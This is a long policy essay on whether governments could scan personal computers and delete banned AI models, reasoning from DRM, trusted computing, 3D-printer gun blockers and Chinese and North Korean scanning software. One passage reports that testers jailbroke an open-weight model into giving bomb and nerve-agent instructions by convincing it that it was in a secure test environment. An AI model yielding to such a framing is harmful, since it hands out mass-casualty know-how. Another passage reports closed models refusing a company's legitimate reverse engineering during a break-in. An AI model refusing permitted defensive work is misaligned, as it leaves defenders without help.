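Supporters can point out that antivirus software already reads people's files, and that few people feel spied on. This is a good answer to the claim that any automatic reading of a disk invades privacy. The same program could check the same files against a few more hashes without reading anything new. Abelson and colleagues reply that antivirus software protects the user, whereas client-side scanning works against the user. People accept antivirus software for that protection, and a compulsory search for files the owner wants to keep gives none. So the comparison shows that the reading can be harmless, but it gives an owner no reason to trust whoever controls the list of hashes.

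A better reply is that the scanner could check files on the computer, delete any match and tell only the owner. Abelson and colleagues say their analysis holds whoever receives the alert, including for systems that only warn the user. This is fair on security, since a hacker can exploit flaws in a scanner that reports nobody, but it goes too far on privacy. If no information leaves the machine, the police do not learn about the owner's politics or sexual interests, and a false match deletes an innocent person's file without damaging their reputation.

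The remaining risk is that the scheme would change. An update could add reporting without the user seeing any difference. If the operator had to publish the code, outside experts could reduce that risk by inspecting the program and monitoring what it sent over the internet. Officials would also want to know whether the ban was working, which they could not learn from a scanner that reported nothing. They could ask for anonymous totals, which would reveal little about any one person as long as the scanner sent no identifying details with them.

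Exceptions make it harder to keep users anonymous. Britain's nudity filter need not report anybody, but adults would have to prove their age to turn it off. A model ban would need exceptions for safety researchers, police and perhaps security companies, and the scanner would need a way to identify their computers. Somebody would then have to keep a register of the people allowed to hold banned models, even if the scanner never reported anyone else.

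## What happened when media companies controlled files on customers' computers?

Record labels, booksellers and game publishers have used digital rights management (DRM) to restrict files on their customers' computers for more than two decades. Their experience is relevant to the objection that a computer should not act against its owner, and it is the best evidence of how long such control lasts. These cases did not involve AI models, so they apply only by analogy.

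### How DRM works

A DRM system gives the customer an encrypted file and a licence that lists the permitted uses, such as playing a film on three devices or running a program for an hour. The seller's player checks the licence, decrypts the file with a key hidden inside the player, and shows the film without letting the customer save the decrypted version. According to *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, by Biddle, England and colleagues, the system has to prevent customers from stripping the encryption and passing the file on, copying the player to another machine, breaking the licence's rules or separating those rules from the file.

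Ordinary encryption protects a message between two people from an outsider who lacks the key. With DRM, the recipient and the outsider are the same person. The customer's computer needs both the encrypted file and the key to play a film, so the seller has to stop the computer's owner from finding the key. But owners of personal computers can read the machine's memory and alter or replace its programs, so DRM that consists only of software depends on hiding the key.

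Concealment can fail quickly, as it did with DVDs. Every player contained a hidden key, and in 1999 programmers extracted one from a poorly protected software player. Their decryption program, DeCSS, spread through websites and newsgroups, and its code was even printed on T-shirts.

### Sony BMG's hidden software

In 2005 Sony BMG, then the world's second-largest record company, was selling music CDs that installed copy protection on Windows computers. Halderman and Felten analysed the two systems it used in *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*. XCP was on 52 albums and more than 4.7 million discs, and MediaMax was on 37 of the company's albums and over 20 million discs.

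Ordinary CD players cannot decrypt music, so the songs were not encrypted and the software had to stop other programs from reading them. Windows ran an installer as soon as somebody inserted a disc. While the licence agreement was on the screen, XCP's installer compared the names of running programs with a list of nearly 200 copying programs. If it found one, it gave the user 30 seconds to close it before ejecting the disc. Users could get past the list by renaming the program, and Sony BMG could not add new programs to the list on discs it had already sold. MediaMax installed its software before showing the agreement and left it there even if the user refused.

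XCP also installed a rootkit, software that hides files and programs from the computer's owner. The rootkit hid anything whose name began with a particular five-character prefix, including XCP itself, so any other program could hide by using the same prefix. Mark Russinovich, a security specialist, discovered the rootkit on his own computer and described it on his blog on 31 October 2005.

Halderman and Felten report that at least two malicious programs used the prefix to hide. Those programs may have done little damage, though. The security company F-Secure found that the versions it had examined by 11 November could not install themselves on a computer running Sony BMG's unpatched software (Mika, *Breplibot Stinx*, 2005).

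Removing the software created new problems. At first, customers had to fill in two online forms and wait days for e-mails before they could uninstall XCP. After complaints, Sony BMG offered simpler uninstallers for XCP and MediaMax, but each left behind a component that let a malicious website run programs on the computer. The first patch for a separate flaw in MediaMax could trigger the attack it was meant to prevent.

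Sony BMG recalled the XCP discs and faced class-action lawsuits and government investigations. It paid California $622,000 in penalties and $128,000 in costs, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Lockyer Announces Settlement with SONY BMG*. The Federal Trade Commission's chairman, Deborah Platt Majoras, said, "Consumers' computers belong to them," and the agency's settlement required Sony BMG to exchange discs and pay customers up to $150 each for computer damage caused by trying to remove the software.

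Halderman and Felten partly blame the companies' different incentives. The software's suppliers were small firms that gained from getting it onto as many computers as possible and had little reputation to lose. Sony BMG had much more at stake but probably knew less about how the software worked. A government that hired a contractor to write a model scanner could have the same problem.

XCP's makers hid the software from Sony BMG's customers, who would otherwise have removed it. Supporters of scanning could fairly reply that a government could announce its scanner and publish the code. Even then, owners would try to remove a compulsory scanner.

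### The books Amazon deleted

In July 2009 Amazon remotely deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from fewer than 2,000 Kindle e-readers, because the seller had no right to publish them. Customers got their money back. Justin Gawronski, a high-school student in Michigan, had written "copious notes" in *1984* for a summer assignment, and the deletion made them useless because they no longer pointed to any passage, according to *Amazon settles suit over deleted Orwell books* (2009). He and another customer sued.

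Something similar could happen to people who save their fine-tuning as an adapter, a small file of changes that works only with the original model. If a scanner deleted the original model, the adapter would still be on the computer but would be unusable without it.

Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, called the deletion "stupid, thoughtless, and painfully out of line with our principles". The company offered to restore the books, notes included, or pay $30. To settle the lawsuit, it agreed to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers $150,000, part of which would go to charity, and promised not to delete or alter works remotely on Kindles bought and used in the United States. TechFlash's *Amazon settles lawsuit over deleted Kindle copy of '1984'* (2009) quotes four exceptions:

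- The user agrees to the change.
- The user asks for a refund or fails to pay.
- A court or regulator orders the change.
- The change is reasonably necessary to protect the consumer, the device or its network, for example by removing harmful code.

Amazon kept the ability to delete books but promised to limit its use. Because the promise made an exception for government orders, it would not have stopped a government from having a banned book removed. A software company that made the same promise about AI models could still take part in a scan-and-delete scheme ordered by a regulator.

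### Bills to control every device

In 2002 U.S. Senator Ernest Hollings of South Carolina introduced a bill that would have required approved copy controls in devices and software that play or copy digital works, including personal computers.

Biddle and colleagues considered a system in which publishers would put a watermark, a hidden mark, in each song or film, and every player would look for the mark and refuse to play a copy without a licence. They expected such a system to fail even if the law required it. Customers would prefer a player without the detector. If the detector was software, even part of the operating system, people could replace it. If it was a chip, tools for removing the marks would make it useless within days, but customers would expect to keep the equipment for years.

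Some of this criticism no longer applies. Manufacturers can now update a detector over the internet, and a model scanner that looked for exact hashes would not need hidden marks. But people could still replace the software.

In 2002, Representative Howard Berman of California proposed a bill that would have protected copyright owners from legal liability if they blocked or disrupted the sharing of their works on file-sharing networks. It would not have let them delete files from a user's computer without permission, and Congress did not pass it. At a hearing in June 2003, Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah said that he would favour destroying the computers of people who downloaded illegally if nothing else worked. After criticism, he said that he did not favour extreme remedies unless moderate ones failed.

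### Why one unprotected copy may be enough

*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* was the work of four Microsoft researchers, who presented it at a workshop on DRM in November 2002. By "darknet" they meant all the ways people share copies, from discs passed between friends to file-sharing networks. Their argument has three assumptions:

1. Some of the people who receive a widely distributed work will have it in a form they can copy.
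2. People will copy it if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link those people.

If one buyer in a million can break a film's protection, ten million sales will produce about ten unprotected copies, which anyone else can copy without any skill. Felten called this "break once, infringe anywhere" on Freedom to Tinker (2002). Copies can spread quickly even without a public website. If everyone with a copy gives it to two new people each week, one copy becomes more than 1.5 million after 13 weeks.

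The researchers thought some attempts at control could work. Courts had effectively shut down Napster, an early music-sharing service, because it relied on a central index of files. Without such an index, people would have to find copies through friends. The researchers thought even weak DRM could work well if those groups of friends were isolated from one another. They also expected companies to obey the law and police their own networks.

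The darknet argument also depends on file size. In 2002 a film took so long to download that renting it was usually easier. At 100 megabits a second, a 4 GB model downloads in about five minutes, while Kimi K3's 1.56 TB takes about 35 hours. The argument is therefore strongest for the small models that run on ordinary laptops.

### Does DRM work for a time?

The best evidence that imperfect protection can still be useful comes from Denuvo, software that makes computer games harder to copy. The economist William Volckmann studied 86 Denuvo games released on the online store Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. In the first twelve weeks after release, games whose protection had been broken earned an average of 15% less (median 20%) than comparable games that were still protected, according to heise's *Games*. After that, breaking the protection made almost no difference, because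 most sales had already happened.

Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports that games lost 20% of their revenue when a crack (an altered copy without the protection) appeared in the first week, but 5% when it appeared after six weeks. Volckmann, the researcher, had to estimate sales from user reviews and player counts. He also found that neither price nor user ratings predicted how quickly a game was cracked, which makes it less likely that the difference arose because hackers chose games that would have sold differently anyway.

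Hackers took about a month to break the first version of Denuvo, a copy-protection system for games, in 2014 and about a year and a half to break its successor, according to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*. Between 2020 and 2025 most protected games stayed uncracked. In December 2025, a group called MKDev demonstrated a bypass that left the game mostly unchanged. It used a hypervisor, a layer of software running beneath Windows, to intercept Denuvo's checks and return the expected answers. Pirates had a working copy of *Resident Evil Requiem* within an hour of its release. By spring 2026 every known game with Denuvo had a crack or a bypass, according to Maruccia's *Denuvo may have reached the end*.

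To use the bypass, players had to put their computers at risk by switching off many of Windows's security features and giving an unofficial program complete control. Some people might take similar risks to avoid a model scanner.

Denuvo, which Irdeto owns, then sued an unidentified hacker known as voices38 in September 2026 over cracks for at least 26 games, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026). The hacker replied that "everything will continue as normal". But after Irdeto went to court to identify voices38, DenuvOwO, a group that had applied the bypass to many games, announced that it was stopping (Sobiraj, 2026, *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*). Legal threats can therefore reduce the supply of cracks when very few people have the skill to make them. People need no such skill to share a published model, however,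 and can now remove its refusals with one command.

A twelve-week delay is valuable to a game publisher, but a dangerous model would still be dangerous afterwards. Delay could still help if it gave people time to prepare, for instance by fixing the software flaws that a hacking model had found. A scan-and-delete scheme would delay people less than DRM does, because it would start only after the ban, and people would have had the model since its release.

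### The cost to security research

Denuvo's lawsuit relies on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 American law. The Act bans breaking the technology that controls access to copyrighted works, or supplying tools to do so. Security researchers often have to take protection software apart to find its flaws, so the law can put them at legal risk as well as pirates.

In 2003, as a graduate student, Halderman published a paper showing that a user could stop MediaMax from installing by holding down the Shift key. The company behind MediaMax said it would sue him, then decided not to. In 2005 he found security problems in Sony BMG's copy protection before Russinovich did, but he delayed publishing while he consulted lawyers, and people kept putting the discs into their computers during the delay.

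The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and since 2016 one of them has covered good-faith security research. It lets researchers break protection but not distribute tools for doing so. A government that made it illegal to tamper with a model scanner would need at least a similar exemption. Otherwise, outsiders could not check the scanner for flaws, or find out whether it searched for files other than models, without legal risk.

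### Could developers lock future models?

DRM starts with an encrypted file and tries to keep it encrypted. Developers publish open weights unencrypted, so anyone who wants to delete them later is in the position of a film studio whose protection has already failed. Developers could release future models in a locked form.

One design would tie each copy to a particular graphics card. The card's maker would put a secret key inside the chip, and the developer would supply encrypted weights with a licence that only that chip could use. The card would decrypt the weights internally, so the owner's other software could not read them. The licence could expire unless the card renewed it online, which would let the developer disable a copy remotely, as it cannot do with open weights. Nvidia already sells data-centre cards that can decrypt data internally, but most home users do not have one.

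The chip matters because software alone protects weights poorly, as Sun and colleagues showed with Android apps. Biddle and colleagues thought it was easier to tie a program to one machine than to protect what they called passive content, such as music. A program can contain its own checks, as Denuvo games do, but music and weights are only data. If somebody extracted the weights from a single card, they would have an ordinary model file that ran on any suitable computer.

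A developer could also make tiny changes to each customer's copy of a model, so that a leaked copy could be traced to its source. Biddle and colleagues warned that people can defeat such marks in music and films by averaging several copies. Averaging copies of a model should work similarly, because the small differences would partly cancel out.

Locking weights in this way would remove much of what people value in open models, because researchers could not examine the numbers and users could not freely fine-tune or quantise them. A locked model would be closer to a closed model that runs at home, although it could still keep users' conversations private. Locking would also apply only to developers who chose it or whose governments required it. If Chinese companies kept publishing unencrypted weights, most hobbyists would have little reason to accept a locked model unless it was much better.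 Cards with such keys would need trusted computing, technology that lets a computer prove to outsiders which software it is running, which raises a separate dispute about owners' control.

### Copyright enforcement against local models

In 2026 the argument over copying reached local AI models. For example, someone can fine-tune an image model on one comic-book artist's drawings and then make new pictures in that style at home. In *Running a Tintin model locally on your laptop might just transform copyright* (Jenkins 2026), a copyright blogger argues that people no longer need a company's online service to make this kind of material.

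*How The Spread Of Local AI Models Makes Copyright Enforcement Harder* (Moody, 2026) draws on that post to criticise the EU's 2019 copyright directive. The directive makes large platforms responsible for much of what their users upload, but when someone runs a model on a laptop, no platform is involved until somebody posts the result. The user's prompts do not reach an AI company either, so copyright owners cannot get records from one. Moody concludes that there is no easy way to police the use of local models, and does not suggest scanning computers.

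Even on platforms, automatic enforcement has proved difficult. Moody cites a report that found most EU countries had only repeated the directive's rule that filters must not block lawful uploads, leaving platforms and courts to work out how to apply it. A scanner on a personal computer would face the same difficulty with a comic-book model, which could be used for piracy, parody or private study. Copyright owners have already asked courts to destroy models trained on their work. If a government built a scanner for dangerous models, copyright owners would have a reason to ask for additions to its blocklist.

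## Should owners be free to run any file on their own computers?

Owners do not have complete freedom now, since images of child sexual abuse are illegal to possess almost everywhere. Writers who object to outside control of computers mostly ask instead whether a computer should enforce rules against its owner. They wrote about music, films and documents, not AI models, but a compulsory scan-and-delete scheme would need the same kind of control.

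### Why a computer cannot simply leave out one program

In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk to a hackers' conference, the novelist and digital rights campaigner Cory Doctorow (2011) argued that legislators mistake programs for features, like hands-free phones in cars. A legislature can ban those phones because a car without one is still a car. Doctorow thinks the computer is more like the wheel. A legislature cannot sensibly ban the wheels that help bank robbers escape, because nobody knows how to make a wheel that works for everyone except robbers.

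A general-purpose computer runs any program it is given, and all programs use the same small set of basic operations. The multiplications that run a banned chatbot also run lawful chatbots, games and photo editors, so a manufacturer can't remove them. Blocking the banned model therefore requires another program that monitors what the owner opens. An owner who wants the model will switch that program off unless its makers hide it or lock it. Doctorow concluded that the closest anyone can get to a computer that runs everything except banned programs is "a computer with spyware", on which outsiders set the rules over the owner's objection. His examples were Sony BMG's hidden software and Nintendo's 3DS games console, which disabled itself if it detected that the owner had altered its built-in software.

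Doctorow slightly overstated his argument. It hardly applies to antivirus software, which owners can turn off. It does apply to a model scanner, because the ban would become voluntary if the government let owners turn the scanner off. Doctorow admitted that some future programs would frighten even him, but he still expected bans on them to fail, as bans on copying had.

Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, says in *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, an essay first written in 2002, that most people think they should control their own computers. He warned of programs that would keep downloading new rules from the internet and applying them to users' work. A company or government that disliked a document could then post an instruction that would stop every computer from opening it. A model blocklist would work in much the same way.

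Stallman's remedy is software whose code anyone can read and change, so that users can remove whatever works against them. GNU Project's *What Does It Mean for Your Computer to Be Loyal?* calls a computer loyal only if no programmable part of it serves somebody other than the user. Its counterexample is a feature of Intel processors that can communicate with Intel remotely unless somebody disables it. A computer with a compulsory model scanner would fail this test even if the scanner deleted only illegal files. Someone who thinks computers should sometimes serve the public against their owners will not accept the test.

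### Trusted computing and remote deletion

Both men were reacting to trusted computing, a plan by Microsoft, Intel and other companies to build security checks into computer hardware. Its most disputed feature was remote attestation. A chip in the computer produces a signed certificate containing hashes of the running software. The owner can send the certificate to a bank or a website, which compares the hashes with those of software it approves. If anybody has altered a program, its hash no longer matches. The owner can refuse to send a certificate but can't send a false one.

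Schoen (2003) acknowledged in *Trusted Computing*, an analysis for the American digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), that attestation helps an owner whose computer has a virus. It also lets a website turn away anyone who uses software its operator dislikes. Schoen passed on a warning from the security specialist Lucky Green that a program could receive a "revocation list" of banned documents and refuse to display them. Owners could not get round the list by altering the program, because attestation would expose the change.

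With trusted computing, a government could enforce a model ban even if owners were able to switch the scanner off, because banks and tax offices would demand a certificate showing that it was on. Defenders of this kind of certification, called attestation, said in 2003 that it was voluntary, and Schoen answered that people would face enormous pressure to agree.

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University and later a co-author of *Bugs in our Pockets*, predicted in *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003) that this would lead to censorship one step at a time. First, a police force would get an order against a picture of child abuse or a manual on sabotaging railway signals, and computers would delete the file or report it. Next, someone suing for libel or breach of copyright would get a similar order. Eventually a dictator's secret police would delete everything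 a dissident had ever written on her computer, including her tax return and her children's birthday cards. If an author refused to censor a defamatory paper, a court could order the word processor's maker to delete it.

More than twenty years later, personal computers do not delete documents on a court's orders. Anderson thought that turning off trusted computing might have intolerable consequences by 2008, and he was wrong about that too. Stallman added a note in 2015 saying that the chips in PCs had failed as a tool for DRM and were harmless. But in 2022 he added another, because newer chips supported remote attestation and Google was using it to check whether Android phones ran an official version of the system. Some banking apps already refused to run on GrapheneOS, a modified Android. The pressure that Schoen and Anderson described now exists on phones, mainly to prevent fraud and keep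 Google in control of Android, but the censorship has not followed. Their predictions show what the technology permits, but they are poor evidence of how quickly governments will use it.

Schoen proposed a compromise called Owner Override, which would let someone sitting at the computer tell the chip to certify whatever software they chose. A virus could not do this, so attestation would still reveal tampering that the owner did not know about. Employers would hold the override for their staff's computers and could still set rules for them. However, games companies could not use attestation to catch cheats. A compulsory model ban could not include Owner Override, because anyone with a banned model would use it to hide the model.

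### Property, freedom and security

Critics of device control often run together three claims, and a reply to one may leave the others standing.

Property rights are a good reason to require a legal process before the state interferes with someone's computer, but a weak reason to say that it never may. People who have paid for a computer can object when somebody else installs software on it or removes their files, as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission did on behalf of Sony BMG's customers. But owning a house does not entitle anyone to keep explosives in it, and police with a warrant can enter and take them. Most people hold a model under the developer's licence, so their property claim to it is weaker than their claim to the computer, unless they have put their own work into fine-tuning it.

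The freedom to read and compute is separate from ownership, since it would apply equally to a borrowed laptop. Anderson argued that remote deletion would let courts unpublish a book, and compared electronic documents with printed Bibles. The authorities easily suppressed the movement around John Wycliffe's English translation of 1380–81, which predated movable type in Europe, but William Tyndale printed more than 50,000 copies of his New Testament before they caught him. A model is only partly like a book, since people can consult it but can also have it write working attack code. The case for this freedom is strong for a general chatbot and very weak for an image model trained to produce child abuse pictures. It also counts against a ban enforced without scanning.

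The third claim is that locks restricting what owners can do make everyone's computer less safe, whether or not the ban is fair. Better engineering could reduce the risk, so the claim depends partly on evidence. Supporters of a ban have the most reason to answer it, because most of the people put at risk would never have downloaded a model.

### What people use local models for

How much a ban would harm people who use local models depends on what they use them for. A lawyer or therapist can have a local model summarise a client's papers without sending them to a company. Researchers can examine the weights and repeat an experiment next year on the same model. A local model also keeps working when a provider withdraws its own, as Anthropic had to do with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

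A recent example comes from computer security. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. When Hugging Face investigated, advanced closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable blocked its attempts at reverse engineering (taking a program apart to work out what it does). Their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack, according to CBS News, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. More than 70 companies argued in a letter that month that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'.

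Hobbyists meet the same refusals. Prakash (2026), in *Local AI Weekly #9*, a newsletter for Linux users, reports that safety checks have interrupted people using Claude Code to reverse-engineer programs, and that OpenAI restricted the accounts of some people examining their own smart televisions. Prakash offers local models as the solution and frames the issue as who gets to say "no" on a person's machine.

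A model that never refuses a defender's requests won't refuse an attacker's either. Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, spent a week manipulating Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6, mainly by convincing it that it was in a secure test environment. CBS News reports that the model then produced bomb-making instructions and recipes for the nerve agent sarin.

How much owners would lose depends on which models are banned. If the blocklist held only a few models built for abuse, most people would lose nothing, and someone who lost one general chatbot could download another. But a ban on every open model that is good at hacking would remove the tools that Hugging Face needed. Lawmakers could exempt security teams, but an exemption that took weeks to obtain would be of little use during a break-in.

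### Banknotes and phone apps

Some devices and software already restrict what their owners can do. Many colour copiers will not copy banknotes, and Adobe Photoshop has blocked users from opening images of many banknotes since about 2004. A group of central banks supplies the detection software, and manufacturers include it voluntarily. Some Photoshop customers complained when they discovered the restriction, but no lasting campaign followed. Apple and Google can also disable apps remotely, as Google did in 2011 to remove malicious apps from Android phones.

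Few people object to the removal of malicious apps from phones, probably because it protects the phone's owner. Banknote detection is a better comparison for scanning for banned AI models, because it does not protect the copier's owner. It seems to have caused little trouble because it restricts people so little. Hardly anyone has a lawful need for a perfect copy of a banknote. The software checks a picture only when somebody opens or copies it, and it does not search the disk or delete anything. Someone who dislikes the check can use another image editor.

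Central banks design their notes to be recognisable, and a forger who changes the design to get past a detector ends up with a worse forgery. But somebody can quantise or fine-tune a banned model, and it will still do what they want. Developers could build a mark into their weights for scanners to find, but people who strip out safeguards would have good reason to remove it. A check for exact copies of a model, made only when a program loads it, would come closest to banknote detection, but it would be easy to evade.

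### Printers that refuse to make guns

3D-printed guns are a harder case. A 3D printer builds objects from a digital design, usually in plastic, and some designs are for guns or gun parts. Police find homemade guns hard to trace because they have no serial numbers. In 2026 New York and California passed laws that could require new printers to block such designs. Doctorow anticipated this kind of dispute in his 2011 talk, where he described a 3D printer as a peripheral that works only with a computer.

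New York's law, signed in May, covers 3D printers and machines that carve objects out of solid material. New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) describes an algorithm that would check each design file and let the machine proceed only if it found that the file would not produce a firearm or an illegal part. The state may build a library of gun designs, including scans of seized weapons, for printer makers and approved experts. They may not publish it, so the public could not check what it contained.

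The rule is not yet in force. A working group has a year from its first meeting to recommend standards, and officials then have nine months to write rules. If the group decides that blocking is not technically feasible, officials don't have to write rules unless it later decides otherwise. The sales ban starts a year after the rules, according to New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), which also exempts gunsmiths who hold state and federal licences and get written permission from the attorney general. The ban will therefore probably start in 2029, if it starts at all.

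On 26 September, California's governor signed Assembly Bill 2047, which concerns gun-blocking technology for 3D printers. From July 2027 the state's Department of Justice must check every three months whether ASTM International, which writes industrial standards, has published a standard for this technology. If it has, and the department finds that the standard shows blocking to be feasible, the department has 24 months to issue guidance, and the bill's restriction on printer sales begins a year later. If no standard exists by 1 July 2029, the department may stop checking, so the restriction may never take effect (*California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law*, 2026). The bill exempts printers already in people's homes, and similar bills in Colorado and Washington had not become law by October (Udinmwen, 2026, *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*).

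An earlier version of the California bill would have made it a crime to disable the blocker with intent to make guns, according to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026). EFF argued that this would in effect criminalise independent open-source printer software, as Tom's Hardware reported in *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill*. The summary of the final law doesn't mention this crime. Without it, the blocker resembles antivirus software that owners can remove, although making the gun itself may still be illegal.

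Supporters see blocking as a way to enforce laws that people can now ignore at home. Eleven states generally prohibit 3D-printed guns, according to the campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety. In 2023 police notified the federal government of nearly 27,500 privately made guns they had recovered, compared with about 1,600 six years earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In California and New York, a push to take aim at guns* (2026). Those figures do not separate printed guns from guns assembled from kits, which Hackaday's *Washington State Bill Seeks To Add Firearms Detection To 3D Printers* (2026) describes as by far the larger problem. An account manager at Physna, which develops software for comparing shapes, says in the Los Angeles Times article that the technology is ready.

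Critics doubt that software can tell a gun part from a harmless one. EFF's Rory Mir says an S-shaped wall hook can resemble the part that turns a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. Michael Weinberg, a specialist in 3D-printing policy, says most home printers lack the computing power for a thorough check, so they would have to send designs to a server. He explains in 3D Printing Industry's *3D Printer Gun Screening Laws Tested by Technical and Enforcement Doubts* that owners could also make a small change to a design or replace the printer's software. EFF contrasts guns with banknotes, which have one specific design, whereas countless shapes can do the few mechanical jobs that make up a gun. Even the head of the Association of 3D Printing, which supports the laws, expects blocking to fail, according to the Los Angeles Times article.

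Supporters of the printer laws reply that even an imperfect check would be useful because it would deter people who act on impulse and lack the skill to get round it. A model scanner could have the same effect. Recognising a model is also easier in one respect, since a scanner need only detect a link to a known file, whereas a printer check must determine an object's purpose from its shape. But the printer laws would affect only designs that somebody tries to print on a newly sold machine, while a scan-and-delete scheme would search files already on computers that people bought before the ban.

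## What have governments done with compulsory scanning software?

China and North Korea have gone furthest in putting scanning software on people's own devices. None of the four systems below looked for AI models, so they are only analogies for a scan-and-delete scheme. Each compared something on the device with a list that the state or its contractor controlled.

| Software | Where it ran | What it checked | What it did on a match |
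|---|---|---|---|
| Green Dam, 2009 | PCs in China | Web addresses, online pictures and typed text | Blocked the page or closed the program |
| Jingwang Weishi, from 2017 | Residents' phones in Xinjiang | 19 types of media and text file | Reported the file and told the owner to delete it |
| Border app, 2019 | Travellers' phones at the Xinjiang border | Every file on the storage card | Gave the result to police, with the owner's messages and contacts |
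| Red Star OS 3.0, about 2013 | Computers in North Korea | Files on the disk and on USB sticks | Deleted the file at once |

### Green Dam

In May 2009 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told computer makers that all new PCs sold after 1 July must come with a filter called Green Dam Youth Escort. The stated aim was to protect children from harmful material online, but the order covered adults' computers too. Green Dam's promoters claimed it was already on more than 53 million PCs marketed for home use, according to *China's Green Dam*, a study by the OpenNet Initiative, a research group that tracks internet censorship.

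Wolchok, Yao and Halderman unscrambled Green Dam's word lists for *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System* (2009) and found politically sensitive phrases, including references to the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, alongside the obscenities. When somebody typed one of these phrases, Green Dam closed the program they were using, even if it was a text editor. OpenNet Initiative found that the browser could also shut down when it suggested a banned address from the user's history, so typing just the letter "e" sometimes closed it.

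Green Dam's makers had copied some of its lists of blocked websites from an American filter. In June they released an update that disabled those lists. After the update, OpenNet Initiative's searches for sexual material brought up no blocked sites, but Green Dam still closed programs over political and religious content. The researchers thought this was probably a mistake. The update also blocked a website that explained how to reset Green Dam's password.

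The Michigan researchers found two serious security flaws in Green Dam in less than 12 hours. One let any website take control of a visitor's computer. The other was that Green Dam fetched its list updates without encryption, so an impostor could have sent a doctored list that ran malicious code. The makers fixed the first flaw within days, but the researchers then found another in just over an hour.

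It is less clear whether Green Dam reported anybody. Abelson and colleagues wrote that it reported banned phrases to the authorities. The OpenNet Initiative found that it kept a log of every site visited, but saw no evidence that the log left the computer.

China's government postponed the Green Dam rule hours before it was due to take effect. McDonald (2009), in *China Web controversy highlights public role*, attributed the delay to domestic and international pressure. On 13 August the minister said that people could choose whether to install Green Dam at home, but that schools and internet cafes would still have to use it, according to Interfax's *Mass installation of China's Green Dam Internet filter not mandatory*. OpenNet Initiative's *Green Dam Enforcement Watered Down* (2009) reported that by October some of those schools and cafes did not have the program or had uninstalled it. Industry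 representatives did not rule out the return of similar controls, according to a US embassy cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*.

### Phone searches in Xinjiang

Such controls returned in one region in 2017, when the authorities in Xinjiang, home to the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples, began requiring residents to install an Android app called Jingwang Weishi, or "Net Guard". Police enforced the rule by checking phones on the street, according to Radio Free Asia's *Uyghurs in China Forced to Install Surveillance App*.

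The Open Technology Fund, which the US government finances, commissioned a review of the code of Jingwang Weishi. The app computed an MD5 hash of each media or text file in the phone's shared storage and compared it with a list that came with the app. A server could send additions to the list. The app sent that server the phone's identifying numbers and the name, size and hash of every matching file, all unencrypted. According to the code, it sent details only of matching files, although BuzzFeed News' *China Is Forcing People To Download An App* reported that it sent details of every file on the phone. The reviewers found no obvious hidden backdoor, but they warned that an update could make worse use of the app's access to files.

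Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) analysed a leaked police database containing a master list of about 50,000 files that police called "violent and terrorist". Some of the files showed beheadings, while others were Quran readings, a documentary about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and two episodes of a travel show that referred to the war in Syria.

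In nine months the app searched 1.2 million phones nearly 11 million times and found listed files on about 1,400, or one phone in 860. Of the roughly 1,000 different files it found, 57% were common religious material and nearly 9% were violent. But 42% of the flagged phones held violent or gruesome material and 12% held common religious material, perhaps partly because one owner can have dozens of Quran chapters, each in its own file. Human Rights Watch had to judge most files by their names and police labels, and could not identify 28% of them.

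People went to prison for having such files. Human Rights Watch obtained a list of more than 2,000 detainees at one camp, and about 200 were there because they or a relative had downloaded or shared such files. A former detainee described a 60-year-old man who was sentenced to six years for sending his daughter a recording of a religious teaching, and she was sentenced to three. Neither account shows whether the app found the files or police learned of them in another way.

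At the border, officers installed a different app on travellers' phones. *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App “BXAQ” 03.2019* (2019), an audit by the German security company Cure53, found that the app copied contacts, calendar entries, call records and text messages, and checked files against a list of hashes. Cure53 inferred that an officer took the unlocked phone, ran the app, uploaded the results to a local police server and then uninstalled it. The auditors had the hashes but could not match any to a file.

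### Red Star OS

North Korea's Red Star OS comes closest to a scan-and-delete scheme. It is a version of Linux that the state's computer centre made to look like Apple's macOS. Version 3.0 leaked online in 2014, and the security researchers Florian Grunow and Niklaus Schiess presented their analysis of it at a hackers' conference the following year. They thought the copy was genuine, but they had never been to North Korea and could not rule out a fake.

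Red Star includes what looks like antivirus software. It scans USB sticks automatically and deletes any file that matches a pattern on its list, playing a sound as it does so. Even an administrator cannot read the list on a running system, and the developers can replace it with an update. Grunow and Schiess extracted the list and found what seemed to be Korean and Chinese phrases, not patterns that identify malware. They suspected that the scanner removed documents the government disliked, but they relied on machine translation and could not confirm this. They also had no evidence of what it had deleted.

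If somebody edits certain Red Star files, the computer restarts, and may keep restarting until it is unusable. A second program, which even an administrator cannot directly stop, adds a coded version of the hard disk's serial number to documents, pictures and videos. ERNW, Grunow's company, noticed a function in this program with "watermarking" in its name. When the researchers attached a USB stick holding a Word document, the document changed although nobody had opened it. Each Red Star computer that handles a picture can add its own number, so the file may come to record everyone who passed it on. Grunow and Schiess worked out how to switch all this off, but doubted that anybody with access only to Red Star could do the same.

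### How a narrow scanner might widen

Function creep is the use of a system for purposes beyond the one that justified it. Applied to a model scanner, the argument has four steps:

1. Somebody builds the scanner and puts it on every computer.
2. The list is secret, so outsiders cannot object to what is on it.
3. Adding an entry costs almost nothing.
4. Police, politicians and companies press for more entries, and the list grows.

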